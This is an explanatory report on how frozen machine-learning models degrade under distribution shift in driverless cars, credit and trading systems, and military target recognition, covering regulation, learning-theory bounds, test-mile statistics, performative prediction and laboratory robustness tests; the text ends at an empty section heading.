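# Fixed AI systems under changing conditions in driving, finance and defence

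## Fixed AI systems and changing conditions in driving, finance and defence

A fixed model is a machine-learning model whose parameters, the numbers set during training, change only when the developer updates it. Developers of driverless cars, credit-scoring systems and military target-recognition software mostly use fixed models. They train a model on past data, test it and release it. The model then applies the same rule to each new camera frame or loan application, even as roads, markets and battlefields change. Engineers use the term distribution shift for the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In driving, finance and defence, the resulting errors can kill people or cause large financial losses.

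In a fixed AI system, only the rule that links inputs to outputs stays the same. A trading model with frozen parameters still reacts to current prices, and a car with a frozen vision system can still download a new map. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues explain in *Distributional shift* that training derives this rule from historical data, and that the rule becomes unreliable once those data no longer resemble the population concerned.

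### Why developers freeze a model

Freezing an AI system lets a developer test one version and apply the results to every copy, and lets an authority approve that version. After a crash or a trading loss, an investigator can load the same parameters and recorded inputs and reproduce the output, unless randomness or hardware timing changes it. An auditor can still examine the version that was running a year later.

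*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, explains that if a car's code rewrites itself after approval, the certificate no longer describes that car. This also affects parts that don't learn. If automatic braking passed its tests with a particular hazard detector, a change in the detector takes the brakes outside the tested combination too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for language models. Between release and retirement, a model file collects benchmark results, integration tests, a review by testers who try to make it misbehave and perhaps an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights.

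Vehicle regulators have leaned towards freezing AI software for some years. At a UN working-party session recorded in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one expert said that AI software would need to be frozen and tested before deployment, and the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of approval-relevant software needs a new approval. The motoring federation FIA (2021) had been blunter, writing in its slides, "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), guidance adopted by the UN's vehicle forum, rules out updates that significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. A harder case, listed as an open issue in UNECE minutes, is a car that learns individually, so that no two cars of one model stay alike.

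Bank supervisors are more relaxed about models that adjust themselves. Some bank models refit their own parameters as data arrive. *PS6/23*, a policy statement from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, covers these in the same clause as ordinary model changes, so a bank may use such models but has to control what they do.

*Position* (2026), which defends systems that go on learning after release, makes a serious case against freezing. It grants that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures, but argues that the policy will either degrade or need people to intervene, and that both are risky. The premise seems right, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because this intervention is just retraining, in which engineers fit the model again on newer data and release the result as an update. However, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) points out that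 even a benign update can remove abilities the old version had, so every update needs complete re-evaluation unless there is a formal guarantee. A developer therefore weighs the risk of keeping an ageing model against the cost of testing a new one from scratch, and the more expensive the tests are, the longer the old version is likely to stay in service.

One proposed solution is to change the safety case, the structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a system once, before deployment, works poorly when its surroundings change over time, and proposes safety cases that evidence from use can strengthen or overturn. The paper notes that the rules for doing so do not exist yet.

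### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an input, such as a camera image or a loan application, and $y$ the right answer for it, such as "pedestrian" or "will default". The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ gives the frequency of every pair of input and answer. It factors in two ways, which DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a toolkit for monitoring data, uses to sort the kinds of shift:

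$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Distribution shift means that $P_{train}(x, y) \neq P_{use}(x, y)$. The type depends on which factor has moved.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A developer trains a car's vision system on daytime images, and the car then drives at night. A lender launches a phone app that brings in younger applicants with short credit histories, though any given history carries the same risk as before. A vehicle detector trained on clear daytime imagery has to work in heavy fog. In each case, the model now receives inputs for which few training examples constrained its rule.

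**Label shift.** The outcomes change in frequency, so $P(y)$ moves, while each outcome still looks the same and $P(x \mid y)$ holds. Cyclists become a larger share of traffic after a city builds cycle lanes. Defaults rise in a downturn while the people who default look, on paper, like earlier defaulters. A military detector trained on equal numbers of target and non-target images goes to a place where targets are rare. The effect can be large, and Bayes' rule gives its size:

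$$P_{use}(y \mid x) \propto P_{train}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_{use}(y)}{P_{train}(y)}$$

Suppose half the training images show a target, and the detector gives an image a 90 per cent chance of showing one, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one image in a hundred shows a target when the detector is in use, the formula multiplies those odds by 1/99, giving 1 to 11, or about 8 per cent. The model still outputs 90 per cent, and an operator who trusts that figure will usually mistake something harmless for a target.

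**Concept drift** occurs when the right answer for a given input changes, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes even if the inputs look the same as before. For example, a city might change what a road marking means. A steady hotel job might stop indicating a safe borrower once a lockdown closes hotels. An army might field a new vehicle variant that resembles a known class but belongs in a different one. More training examples from before the change do not help, because their labels are now wrong.

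Real events mix the three kinds of shift, which can be hard to tell apart from outside. A lender who sees more defaults cannot tell from the count alone whether the usual kind of borrower is defaulting more often or a new kind has started to default. Terminology also varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates label shift with a class that was missing from training altogether. This is the extreme case of the formula above, where $P_{train}(y)$ is zero and reweighting cannot correct the output.

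### What makes conditions change

The type of shift describes how the data changed, but not why. The cause matters at least as much in deciding how far to trust a test.

Some changes, such as fog, a recession or road crews moving a lane, happen whether or not anyone has deployed an AI system. Hodge and colleagues include changes in the equipment itself, such as camera mountings loosening and lenses blurring. They also mention a car built for US roads and imported to the UK, where only the car's location has changed. *Distributional shift* separates sudden drift, as when the COVID-19 lockdowns changed what people bought, from gradual drift, as when unemployment creeps up, and from cyclic drift, which returns with the seasons or, less regularly, with inflation and market mood. Old records are useful against all of these changes because, although the next recession will differ from the last,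 for example, nobody will have designed it to defeat a credit model.

Other changes are reactions to the system. Borrowers learn which answers raise their score, other traders notice an algorithm's patterns and trade ahead of it, and pedestrians may step out more boldly in front of cars that always yield. The ITF wants safety rules for automated vehicles to account for how the vehicles and their surroundings influence each other. Data from before a system's release cannot contain reactions to it, so a model can pass every test on historical data and still change the conditions that made it accurate.

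Opponents such as fraudsters and enemy forces look for inputs that a model gets wrong and produce more of them, so its average error rate on past data is a poor guide to the rate they will cause. On a smaller scale, *Distributional shift* notes that a spam filter can fail on a new form of spam while assigning high confidence to its wrong answer. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes stickers and similar modifications to physical objects that fool computer vision in the real world. Reactions to a model can be hard to distinguish from attacks on it, as when a borrower rounds up his income, but a bank that expects only reactions will test for the wrong thing.

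### Operating limits and fallback

Car developers deal with change partly by restricting an automated vehicle to its operational design domain, the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times, in which it is designed to work. The National Academies give the example of a system for freeways, in daytime and good weather, which would check its position by satellite and use a camera to check the light and fog. The camera check is a learned component that can make errors, so the car may not detect that it has left its domain.

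A system can also fail inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the domain from the smaller region that the model has actually learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain but outside what the model covers. Training can also simply fail to teach the model a particular sign, leaving a gap among otherwise familiar ones. And conditions inside the domain can change while its written description stays the same, as when electric scooters appeared on "city streets by day". The National Academies conclude that systems in such open surroundings need an outer loop, in which engineers collect novel cases, retrain the model and extend the system to handle them.

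Finance and defence have looser equivalents. A bank records what it approved a model for, and a commander can limit a weapon's use to a set area and period.

A system's fallback is what it does, or who takes over, when it can no longer do its task safely. A car can usually slow down and stop, though stopping in a live motorway lane is also dangerous. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment to the UN's draft regulation on automated driving, seems to reflect this danger. In one table, it replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with a fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition, which is a weaker assurance. (The draft regulation went to governments on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object (United Nations, 2026).) A trading firm can switch its system off in a second, but it still holds positions that can gain or lose value, and selling them in a hurry may push the price down further. A weapon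 can hold fire or pass the decision to an operator, but it may be impossible to recall once fired.

The table compares typical cases; each sector has exceptions to every row.

| | Driving | Finance | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause of change | The world itself: weather, roadworks, new kinds of vehicle | Recessions and interest rates; reactions of borrowers and traders; fraudsters | Enemy forces that adapt on purpose; also terrain and weather |
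| Speed of change | Minutes for weather, months or years for roads and traffic | Seconds in trading, weeks in fraud, months or years in lending | Often days to months, at a pace the enemy partly sets |
| Time until an error is noticed | Seconds for a crash; a near miss may go unrecorded | Minutes for a trading loss, months or years for a bad loan | From at once to never, if nobody can inspect the target |
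| Who is harmed | Passengers and other road users | The firm, its customers and investors, at worst the wider market | Soldiers and civilians |
| Safe fallback | Usually: slow down and stop | Partial: trading stops but positions remain; a lender can return to manual review | Before firing, hold or hand over; afterwards often none |

The finance column covers two businesses, trading and lending, in which errors come to light at different speeds. An automated trading system can lose a fortune in a few hours, and the loss is widely known the same day. A lender with an outdated credit model can approve bad loans unnoticed for a year because borrowers take time to default, and by then the same error affects thousands of contracts.

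### What "safety-critical" means

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. The National Academies define harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military use.

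Driving and defence easily fit this definition. The National Academies' table of common safety-critical systems includes car collision avoidance and missile guidance, but nothing from finance. Other definitions are wider. Hodge and colleagues count "substantial economic loss" among the consequences, and the ITF's glossary mentions financial loss. However, the examples Hodge and colleagues list are vehicles, robots and similar systems, and include no banks.

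So financial failure belongs here only by extension, and the extension has limits. A bank can hold capital against a loss and compensate a customer afterwards, but neither works for a death. Banks also call the problem by their own name, model risk, which means the possible loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. They have their own supervisory guidance too, which US regulators replaced in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Finance still belongs in the comparison because its models face the same three kinds of shift, and its records show the effects of time better than those of the other two sectors.

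### The evidence each sector has

Some of the evidence can only come from use. The National Academies found that tests of how a system responds to novelty assume that future novelties will resemble those engineers already know about, an assumption nobody can check before deployment. How much evidence from use reaches the public depends heavily on the sector.

Of the three fields, driving has the most public evidence. Researchers can alter road images in a controlled way and measure the resulting errors, driverless fleets generate crash reports, and US authorities publish investigations and software recalls, in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the road-safety regulator and fixes it with a software update. Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven, so the ITF asks governments to collect distances along with incidents. Finance has decades of dated prices and loan records,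 so a researcher can fit a model on one period and test it on the next. It also has simulated markets and a few detailed inquiries into trading disasters, but banks share most of what they learn from monitoring their models only with their supervisors. In defence, the public evidence consists of laboratory tests on target images, accounts of exercises and reports from wars, often from parties with an interest in how well a weapon appears to work. Armed forces rarely publish how many times a system was used, so error rates can seldom be calculated, even when individual errors are well documented.

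## What theory can and cannot guarantee when conditions change

Learning theory, the mathematics of how well a trained model does on new data, gives firm guarantees only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that if a system is used mostly on cases that its training data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large. A theorem about a fixed model in changed conditions must therefore assume something about how much the conditions have changed. Its value to a carmaker, a bank or an army depends largely on whether anyone can check that assumption before the model fails.

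### A ceiling on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, for a model $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes,

$$\varepsilon_{new}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{old}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_{old}, P_{new}) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_{old}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{new}(h)$ are the model's error rates in the old and new conditions. The divergence $d$ measures the difference between the old and new inputs by how often models of this type disagree on them. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of such models, between a pair's rate of disagreement on old inputs and its rate on new ones. The term $\lambda$ is the sum of the old and new error rates of the best joint model, the single model for which that sum is lowest.

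Suppose, as an illustration, that a pedestrian detector gets 2 per cent of daytime images wrong, that the divergence between day and dusk images is 0.30, and that the best joint model's two errors add up to 1 per cent. The ceiling on the detector's error at dusk is then

$$0.02 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30) + 0.01 = 0.18$$

or 18 per cent, nine times the test result.

The same numbers illustrate the proof. Suppose the joint model errs on 0.4 per cent of day images and 0.6 per cent of dusk images. By day, the detector and the joint model can disagree on at most 2.4 per cent of images, because wherever they disagree one of them is wrong. Disagreement between any two models can grow by at most half the divergence, here 15 percentage points, so at dusk these two can disagree on at most 17.4 per cent of images. Adding the joint model's own 0.6 per cent error, the detector's error at dusk is at most 18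 per cent. The true figure may be far lower, since much of what distinguishes dusk from day may not affect the detector.

An engineer can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse this classifier does, the smaller the divergence. But a finite sample requires adding a correction to the bound, and the correction grows with the flexibility of the class of models. For a class with a VC dimension (the usual measure of that flexibility) of 1,000 and a million images from each set of conditions, the correction in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about 0.68, which would raise the ceiling from 18 to 86 per cent. Modern vision networks are far more flexible than that. The bound therefore helps show what can go wrong, but a regulator is unlikely to certify a car with it.

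The more serious difficulty is $\lambda$, because calculating it requires knowing how often a model is wrong in the new conditions, and someone has to supply the right answers to check against. A lender's applications might look exactly the same before and after a lockdown, so that $d$ is zero. If the right answer has flipped for 10 per cent of them, every model is wrong about each of those applicants either before or after the lockdown. Its two errors therefore add up to at least 10 per cent, and $\lambda$ is at least 0.10. If the lender assumes that $\lambda$ is 1 per cent, as in a normal year, it will calculate a ceiling of 3 per cent for a model whose true error is now between 8 and 12 per cent, and it will not be able to detect the mistake from the unlabelled applications.

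Ben-David and colleagues focus on the case where $\lambda$ is small. That seems reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves to a new user, because people mostly agree on what spam is. The assumption is riskier when borrowers enter a recession or an enemy fields new vehicles. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a related bound with separate terms for change in the inputs and change in the right answers. This makes concept drift easier to see, but calculating the drift term still requires the right answers from the new conditions.

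Even a modest number of labels from the new conditions helps. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mix of old and new examples, in which the error on new examples gets weight $\alpha$ and the error on old ones gets $1-\alpha$. The shift can then make the error that the developer minimises differ from the error in the new conditions by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda)$. In the dusk example, $\alpha = 0.75$ cuts that limit from 16 percentage points to 4, but relying more on the small new sample adds statistical error. A carmaker can pay people to label dusk images within days, but lenders and armies often get the correct labels late or never.

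### What test miles prove

A carmaker could skip these bounds and simply test the finished car on the road. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, worked out how far it would have to drive. If a car has the same small probability $r$ of a fatal failure in every mile, and the miles are independent, it completes $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-r)^n$, or very nearly $e^{-rn}$. The tester wants $n$ to be so large that a car no better than the benchmark would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

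$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The benchmark is the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time, though driverless fleets have since driven much further.

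The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. It takes about 11 billion miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference if it exists. Testing for less severe events takes far fewer miles: 3.9 million without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and, according to RAND testimony, 1.12 in 2015, slightly above the 2013 figure.

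The derivation holds only if $r$ is the same for every mile, and a change of roads breaks that condition. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of the 275 million miles were snowy. By the same formula, 2.75 million snowy miles without a death rule out only a death rate in snow above 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the benchmark. If the fleet then moves to a city where a third of the miles are snowy, its overall death rate could be about 33 times the human rate without contradicting the test record.

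New software is a harder case because nobody can tell which of the old miles resemble the new version's driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version that did the driving. On that view, a developer who updated the hundred-car fleet every month would test each version for about 1.8 million miles, less than 1 per cent of what it needs.

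Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, think this throws away too much. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that he or she can defend, and then adopts whichever probability distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$, before any road test, that the car's fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. For a clean record, their theorem gives the miles needed to claim with confidence $c$ that the rate is no higher than the benchmark $p$:

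$$n = \frac{1}{p - \epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

If the goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers and $c = 0.95$, an assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car meets it needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. The prior confidence might come from simulation, or from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means.

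Zhao and colleagues then consider what happens if the car moves to a new city, or a new version replaces the old one, after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the change made nothing worse, all the old miles count and no new ones are necessary. At 99 per cent certainty, the car needs about 19 million new miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test. The requirement can exceed the original test because the assessor had strong grounds for believing that the old version met its goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. More old miles eventually stop helping, because they cannot rule out the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is bad.

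*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that has driven through winter and now faces summer in the same city. In its numerical example, bad conditions such as rain and darkness fall from 14 to 9 per cent of driving scenarios, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly one for every eight. This is an easy case because the software stays the same and the conditions improve. A carmaker going from summer into winter could hardly claim that the new conditions are no worse.

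Conservative methods can also mislead when the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards. They found that assessors using such data can make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to be cautious.

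Simulation also greatly reduces the miles needed to estimate a crash rate. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, make dangerous events more frequent in simulated traffic and then reweight the results to recover the natural crash rate. But the simulated drivers copy recorded human behaviour, so the estimate holds for traffic like that in the recordings.

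I would put more trust in the Bayesian reply than in either extreme, full credit or none.

It still depends on the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm. Miles driven before the change cannot justify that confidence, just as unlabelled data cannot be used to estimate $\lambda$.

### When people react to the model

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how governments used statistical models to choose policies, an argument now called the Lucas critique. The models projected patterns from past data under a new policy. Lucas objected that these patterns came from people who had adapted to the old policy and would behave differently under the new one. For example, low unemployment had tended to go with high inflation, but if a government raised inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and the pattern would no longer hold.

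A lender's model can undermine itself in the same way. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when the bank uses a model with parameters $\theta$. The distribution shift comes partly from the model. RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) had already raised the same problem in driving, where pedestrians trust the car to stop.

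The usual response is to retrain, but each new model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues work through a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the coin can stand for a risky loan. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group would default if the lender predicted 50 per cent, and that each point added to the prediction adds 0.2 points to the default rate through higher interest. (The rates are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) With $q$ for the prediction and $p$ for the actual default rate,

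$$p = 0.70 + 0.2\,(q - 0.50)$$

A model trained on the first data predicts that 70 per cent of borrowers will default, but 74 per cent do. If the lender keeps that model, its prediction stays 4 points too low. If the lender retrains, the next model predicts 74 per cent and 74.8 per cent default. The one after predicts 74.8 per cent and 74.96 per cent default, and with further retraining the predicted and actual rates converge on 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because retraining there returns the same model.

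A stable model need not be the best one, even by the lender's own measure. In this example, the lender minimises squared prediction error by predicting a default rate of about 83 per cent, and about 77 per cent of borrowers then default. The prediction overstates the risk, but it pushes more people into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Low error after deployment can therefore be poor evidence that a model serves anyone well.

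Retraining settles in the example because people react by less than the prediction moves. The general condition is

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that their distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the model's loss, its penalty for errors, curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Weak reactions and a well-defined best model make retraining settle; with strong reactions, each correction can set off a larger one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any of the three assumptions fails. Neural networks generally fail the one about curvature, at least when theorists state it in terms of parameters, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*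 (2023) reformulates the problem in terms of the network's predictions instead.

Researchers have since widened the range of cases in which retraining settles on a stable model. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, did this by training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. For cases where people react strongly to the model, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a result by Farina and Perdomo in which the developer keeps a set of successive versions and picks among them at random. Under suitable training, the mixture is approximately stable however people react, even if no single version is. A lender might be able to do this, but it would be hard to reconcile with a vehicle approval that covers one exact version.

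All of this theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the lender uses it. A recession breaks that assumption, so a lender who sees defaults rise after an update still has to work out how much of the rise the update caused.

### Why opponents are worse than bad luck

If $e(x)$ is the probability that a model makes an error on input $x$, a test estimates the average of $e(x)$ over the input distribution $P(x)$. An opponent who controls the input can choose the $x$ where $e(x)$ is largest.

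Suppose a target-recognition model misses 2 per cent of vehicles in testing, exactly those covered with one pattern of camouflage netting. If the enemy discovers this and covers all its vehicles with that netting, the model misses all of them, even though its output for any given image hasn't changed. If the enemy has netting for only one vehicle in ten, the model misses 10 per cent, which is still five times the test rate.

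More random testing does little to protect a model against an opponent. By the formula for test miles, a model that passes 300 random tests without an error could still fail every time in a region that makes up 1 per cent of inputs. After a million such tests, that region could still make up three inputs in a million. That may be small enough when the hazard is weather, but an opponent needs only one such region and has a reason to search for it. Freezing the model makes the search easier, because someone who captures a copy can try inputs on it for as long as the army keeps that version in service.

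The theorems about shift guarantee little here. If the share of vehicles with netting rises from 2 to 100 per cent, half the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can reach 0.98, and a ceiling on error near 100 per cent is useless. The theory of performative prediction does cover people who alter their data to get a better result, but its guarantee for retraining requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. That condition fails if an enemy switches from netting to decoys as soon as an updated model recognises netting.

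Opponents are limited because they have to find the weakness, spend resources exploiting it and keep it secret long enough to matter. Developers can also make the worst case less severe. Dietterich recommends deliberately collecting training data to cover every scenario, then checking that the model's output changes almost linearly between neighbouring examples. He cautions that the available methods for this check may not scale. The check also doesn't cover inputs far from any training example.

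### Margins of error under shift

A model's errors would do less harm if each output came with a reliable margin of error. Conformal prediction can add one to any fixed model's outputs. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the split version, in which the developer holds back $n$ examples from training and records the size of the model's error on each. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, the margin is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these errors.

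With 99 examples and a target of 90 per cent, the margin on either side of the prediction is the 90th smallest error. If a bank's model predicts a loss of £1,000 on a loan and the 90th smallest error is £400, the interval runs from £600 to £1,400. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the hundred cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the hundred ranks. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but the intervals are wide. The 90 per cent is an average over all cases, so the interval may cover salaried borrowers more often than self-employed ones.

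Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* limits the damage by the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\text{coverage in new conditions} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - TV(P_{old}, P_{new})$$

When the distance between the two distributions is 0.15, a nominal 90 per cent interval is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 75 per cent of the time. At a distance of 0.90, the guaranteed coverage falls to zero. The distance depends on the right answers as well as the inputs, so missing labels are again a problem. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls the distance impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions' densities.

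Barber and colleagues show the effect on real data about electricity use in Australia. Over a substantial stretch of time, the coverage of standard conformal intervals fell far below the 90 per cent target. They then gave recent examples more weight, for instance by multiplying an example's weight by 0.99 for each step into the past, so that one from a hundred steps ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. With weights $w_i$, the loss of coverage is at most

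$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

where $Z$ is the whole sequence of data and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and the $i$-th old case swapped. Old cases that differ a lot from the new one do less damage if their weight is small. The weighted intervals kept roughly to 90 per cent on the electricity data. They also prove a tighter version in which only changes in the model's errors count, so drift in a feature that the model ignores costs nothing.

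The method adapts the model's margin of error while the model stays frozen, which makes it attractive for systems that need approval. But it needs a steady supply of recent correct answers. An electricity company learns the true demand almost at once, and a trading firm soon sees where prices went. For a two-year loan, the newest complete examples are two years old. In defence, there may be no trustworthy answers from the current battlefield.

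### From error rates to numbers of failures

An error rate becomes a number of failures only when the system meets the situation that causes them, and goes on meeting it until someone intervenes. A simple model of exposure multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{failures} = \text{encounters per week} \times \text{failure probability} \times \text{weeks until repair}$$

In one invented example, a driverless fleet comes across a new type of roadworks 40 times a week, handles it wrongly 10 per cent of the time and is repaired after five weeks. The expected number of failures is $40 \times 0.10 \times 5 = 20$. In another, a trading system sends 100 faulty orders a second for ten minutes before anyone stops it. That makes $100 \times 600 = 60{,}000$ faulty orders, 3,000 times as many failures in about one five-thousandth of the time. These counts ignore severity. One of the 20 driving failures could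 kill someone, while most of the 60,000 orders might lose a few pounds each.

The two systems need different precautions. Stopping the trading system after one second instead of ten minutes would cut the faulty orders from 60,000 to 100, so an automatic cut-off would help more than almost any improvement in the model. The fleet operator has weeks to act. While engineers prepare an update, it can route cars around the roadworks, which reduces encounters, or have them slow down there, which may reduce the failure probability.

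The multiplication treats the three quantities as independent, but an enemy who finds a weakness raises both the failure probability and the number of encounters, and may hide the failures to delay the repair. Errors are also less random across a fleet than among human drivers, because every car runs the same fixed model and may misread the same sign in the same way.

Repair time includes testing. In the roadworks example, each extra week of testing means four more expected failures if the fleet keeps driving as before, but a rushed update may introduce a new fault in every car. The operator can avoid this trade-off by keeping the cars away from the roadworks until the tests are done, though this reduces the service.

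## Laboratory tests of driving and target-recognition models

Laboratory tests measure how much worse a fixed model does after conditions change, while learning theory only gives an upper limit. The tester trains a model in one set of conditions, freezes its parameters and changes one factor, such as the weather, the city or the angle of a sensor. The tester then measures the drop in the model's score. This is possible because the tester has correct labels for both sets of conditions, whereas the theory is weakened by missing labels.

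*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained object detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another collection, ACDC. The collections also differ in country and camera, so the weather may not explain all of any drop in performance.

Most of these tests measure how models perform under covariate shift. Fog changes how a pedestrian looks but not the correct label, so the tester can label the new images by the old rules. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model during use, also covers only covariate shift. Concept drift is harder to simulate because the tester would have to know in advance how the right answers will change.

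### A new city

Moving to another city changes the road layout, signs and traffic together. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained SparseDrive, a system that plans a path from camera images, only on recorded drives from Boston. In Boston, its planned path differed from the human driver's by 0.61 metres on average, and 0.01 per cent of its plans led to a collision. In three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, the path error was between 1.06 and 1.32 metres and the collision rate between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. The worst district's collision rate was therefore about 50 times Boston's, but this ratio is imprecise because the Boston rate is rounded. A published 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true ratio could be between about 34 and 100.

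*TerraZero* (2026) found no such loss. It trained a driving policy, the part of a system that chooses the car's actions, in simulation on maps of US cities and then tested it on maps of Singapore. The policy scored 0.747 for realism there, against 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. The paper concludes that the policy follows whatever lanes it finds and has not memorised which side of the road to drive on. The two results are compatible if most of SparseDrive's loss comes from interpreting unfamiliar camera images, though neither experiment tests that.

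A low score in a new place can also come from a flaw in the test. *TerraZero*'s policies scored poorly for realism in Boston and Pittsburgh, but on those maps the scoring software also judged recorded human drivers to be off the road unusually often. *TerraZero* attributes this to the way its researchers converted the maps.

### Letting the model drive

The researchers compared SparseDrive's plans with a recording, so the next camera image was the same whatever the model planned. This is called open-loop testing. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's steering and braking and generates the next image from the car's new position. A small steering error then produces a view from slightly off-centre, which the training drives rarely include. The model's own errors therefore add to the distribution shift, and the next error may be larger.

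Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, ran closed-loop tests in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. Their main training set showed cars on a country road on dry summer days. They then changed up to three of five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users. Going from country to town reduced performance by about 31 per cent, as did going from day to night. Replacing the cars with animals or other road users reduced it by about 10 per cent, and moderate rain reduced it by about 7 per cent.

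The losses did not simply add up. Some pairs of changes partly cancelled each other out, while changing the season and the time of day together was especially harmful. A tester therefore can't predict a model's performance on winter nights from its scores on winter days and summer nights. These few factors alone allow 96 combinations in principle, and real roads vary in many more ways.

### Rare events on the road

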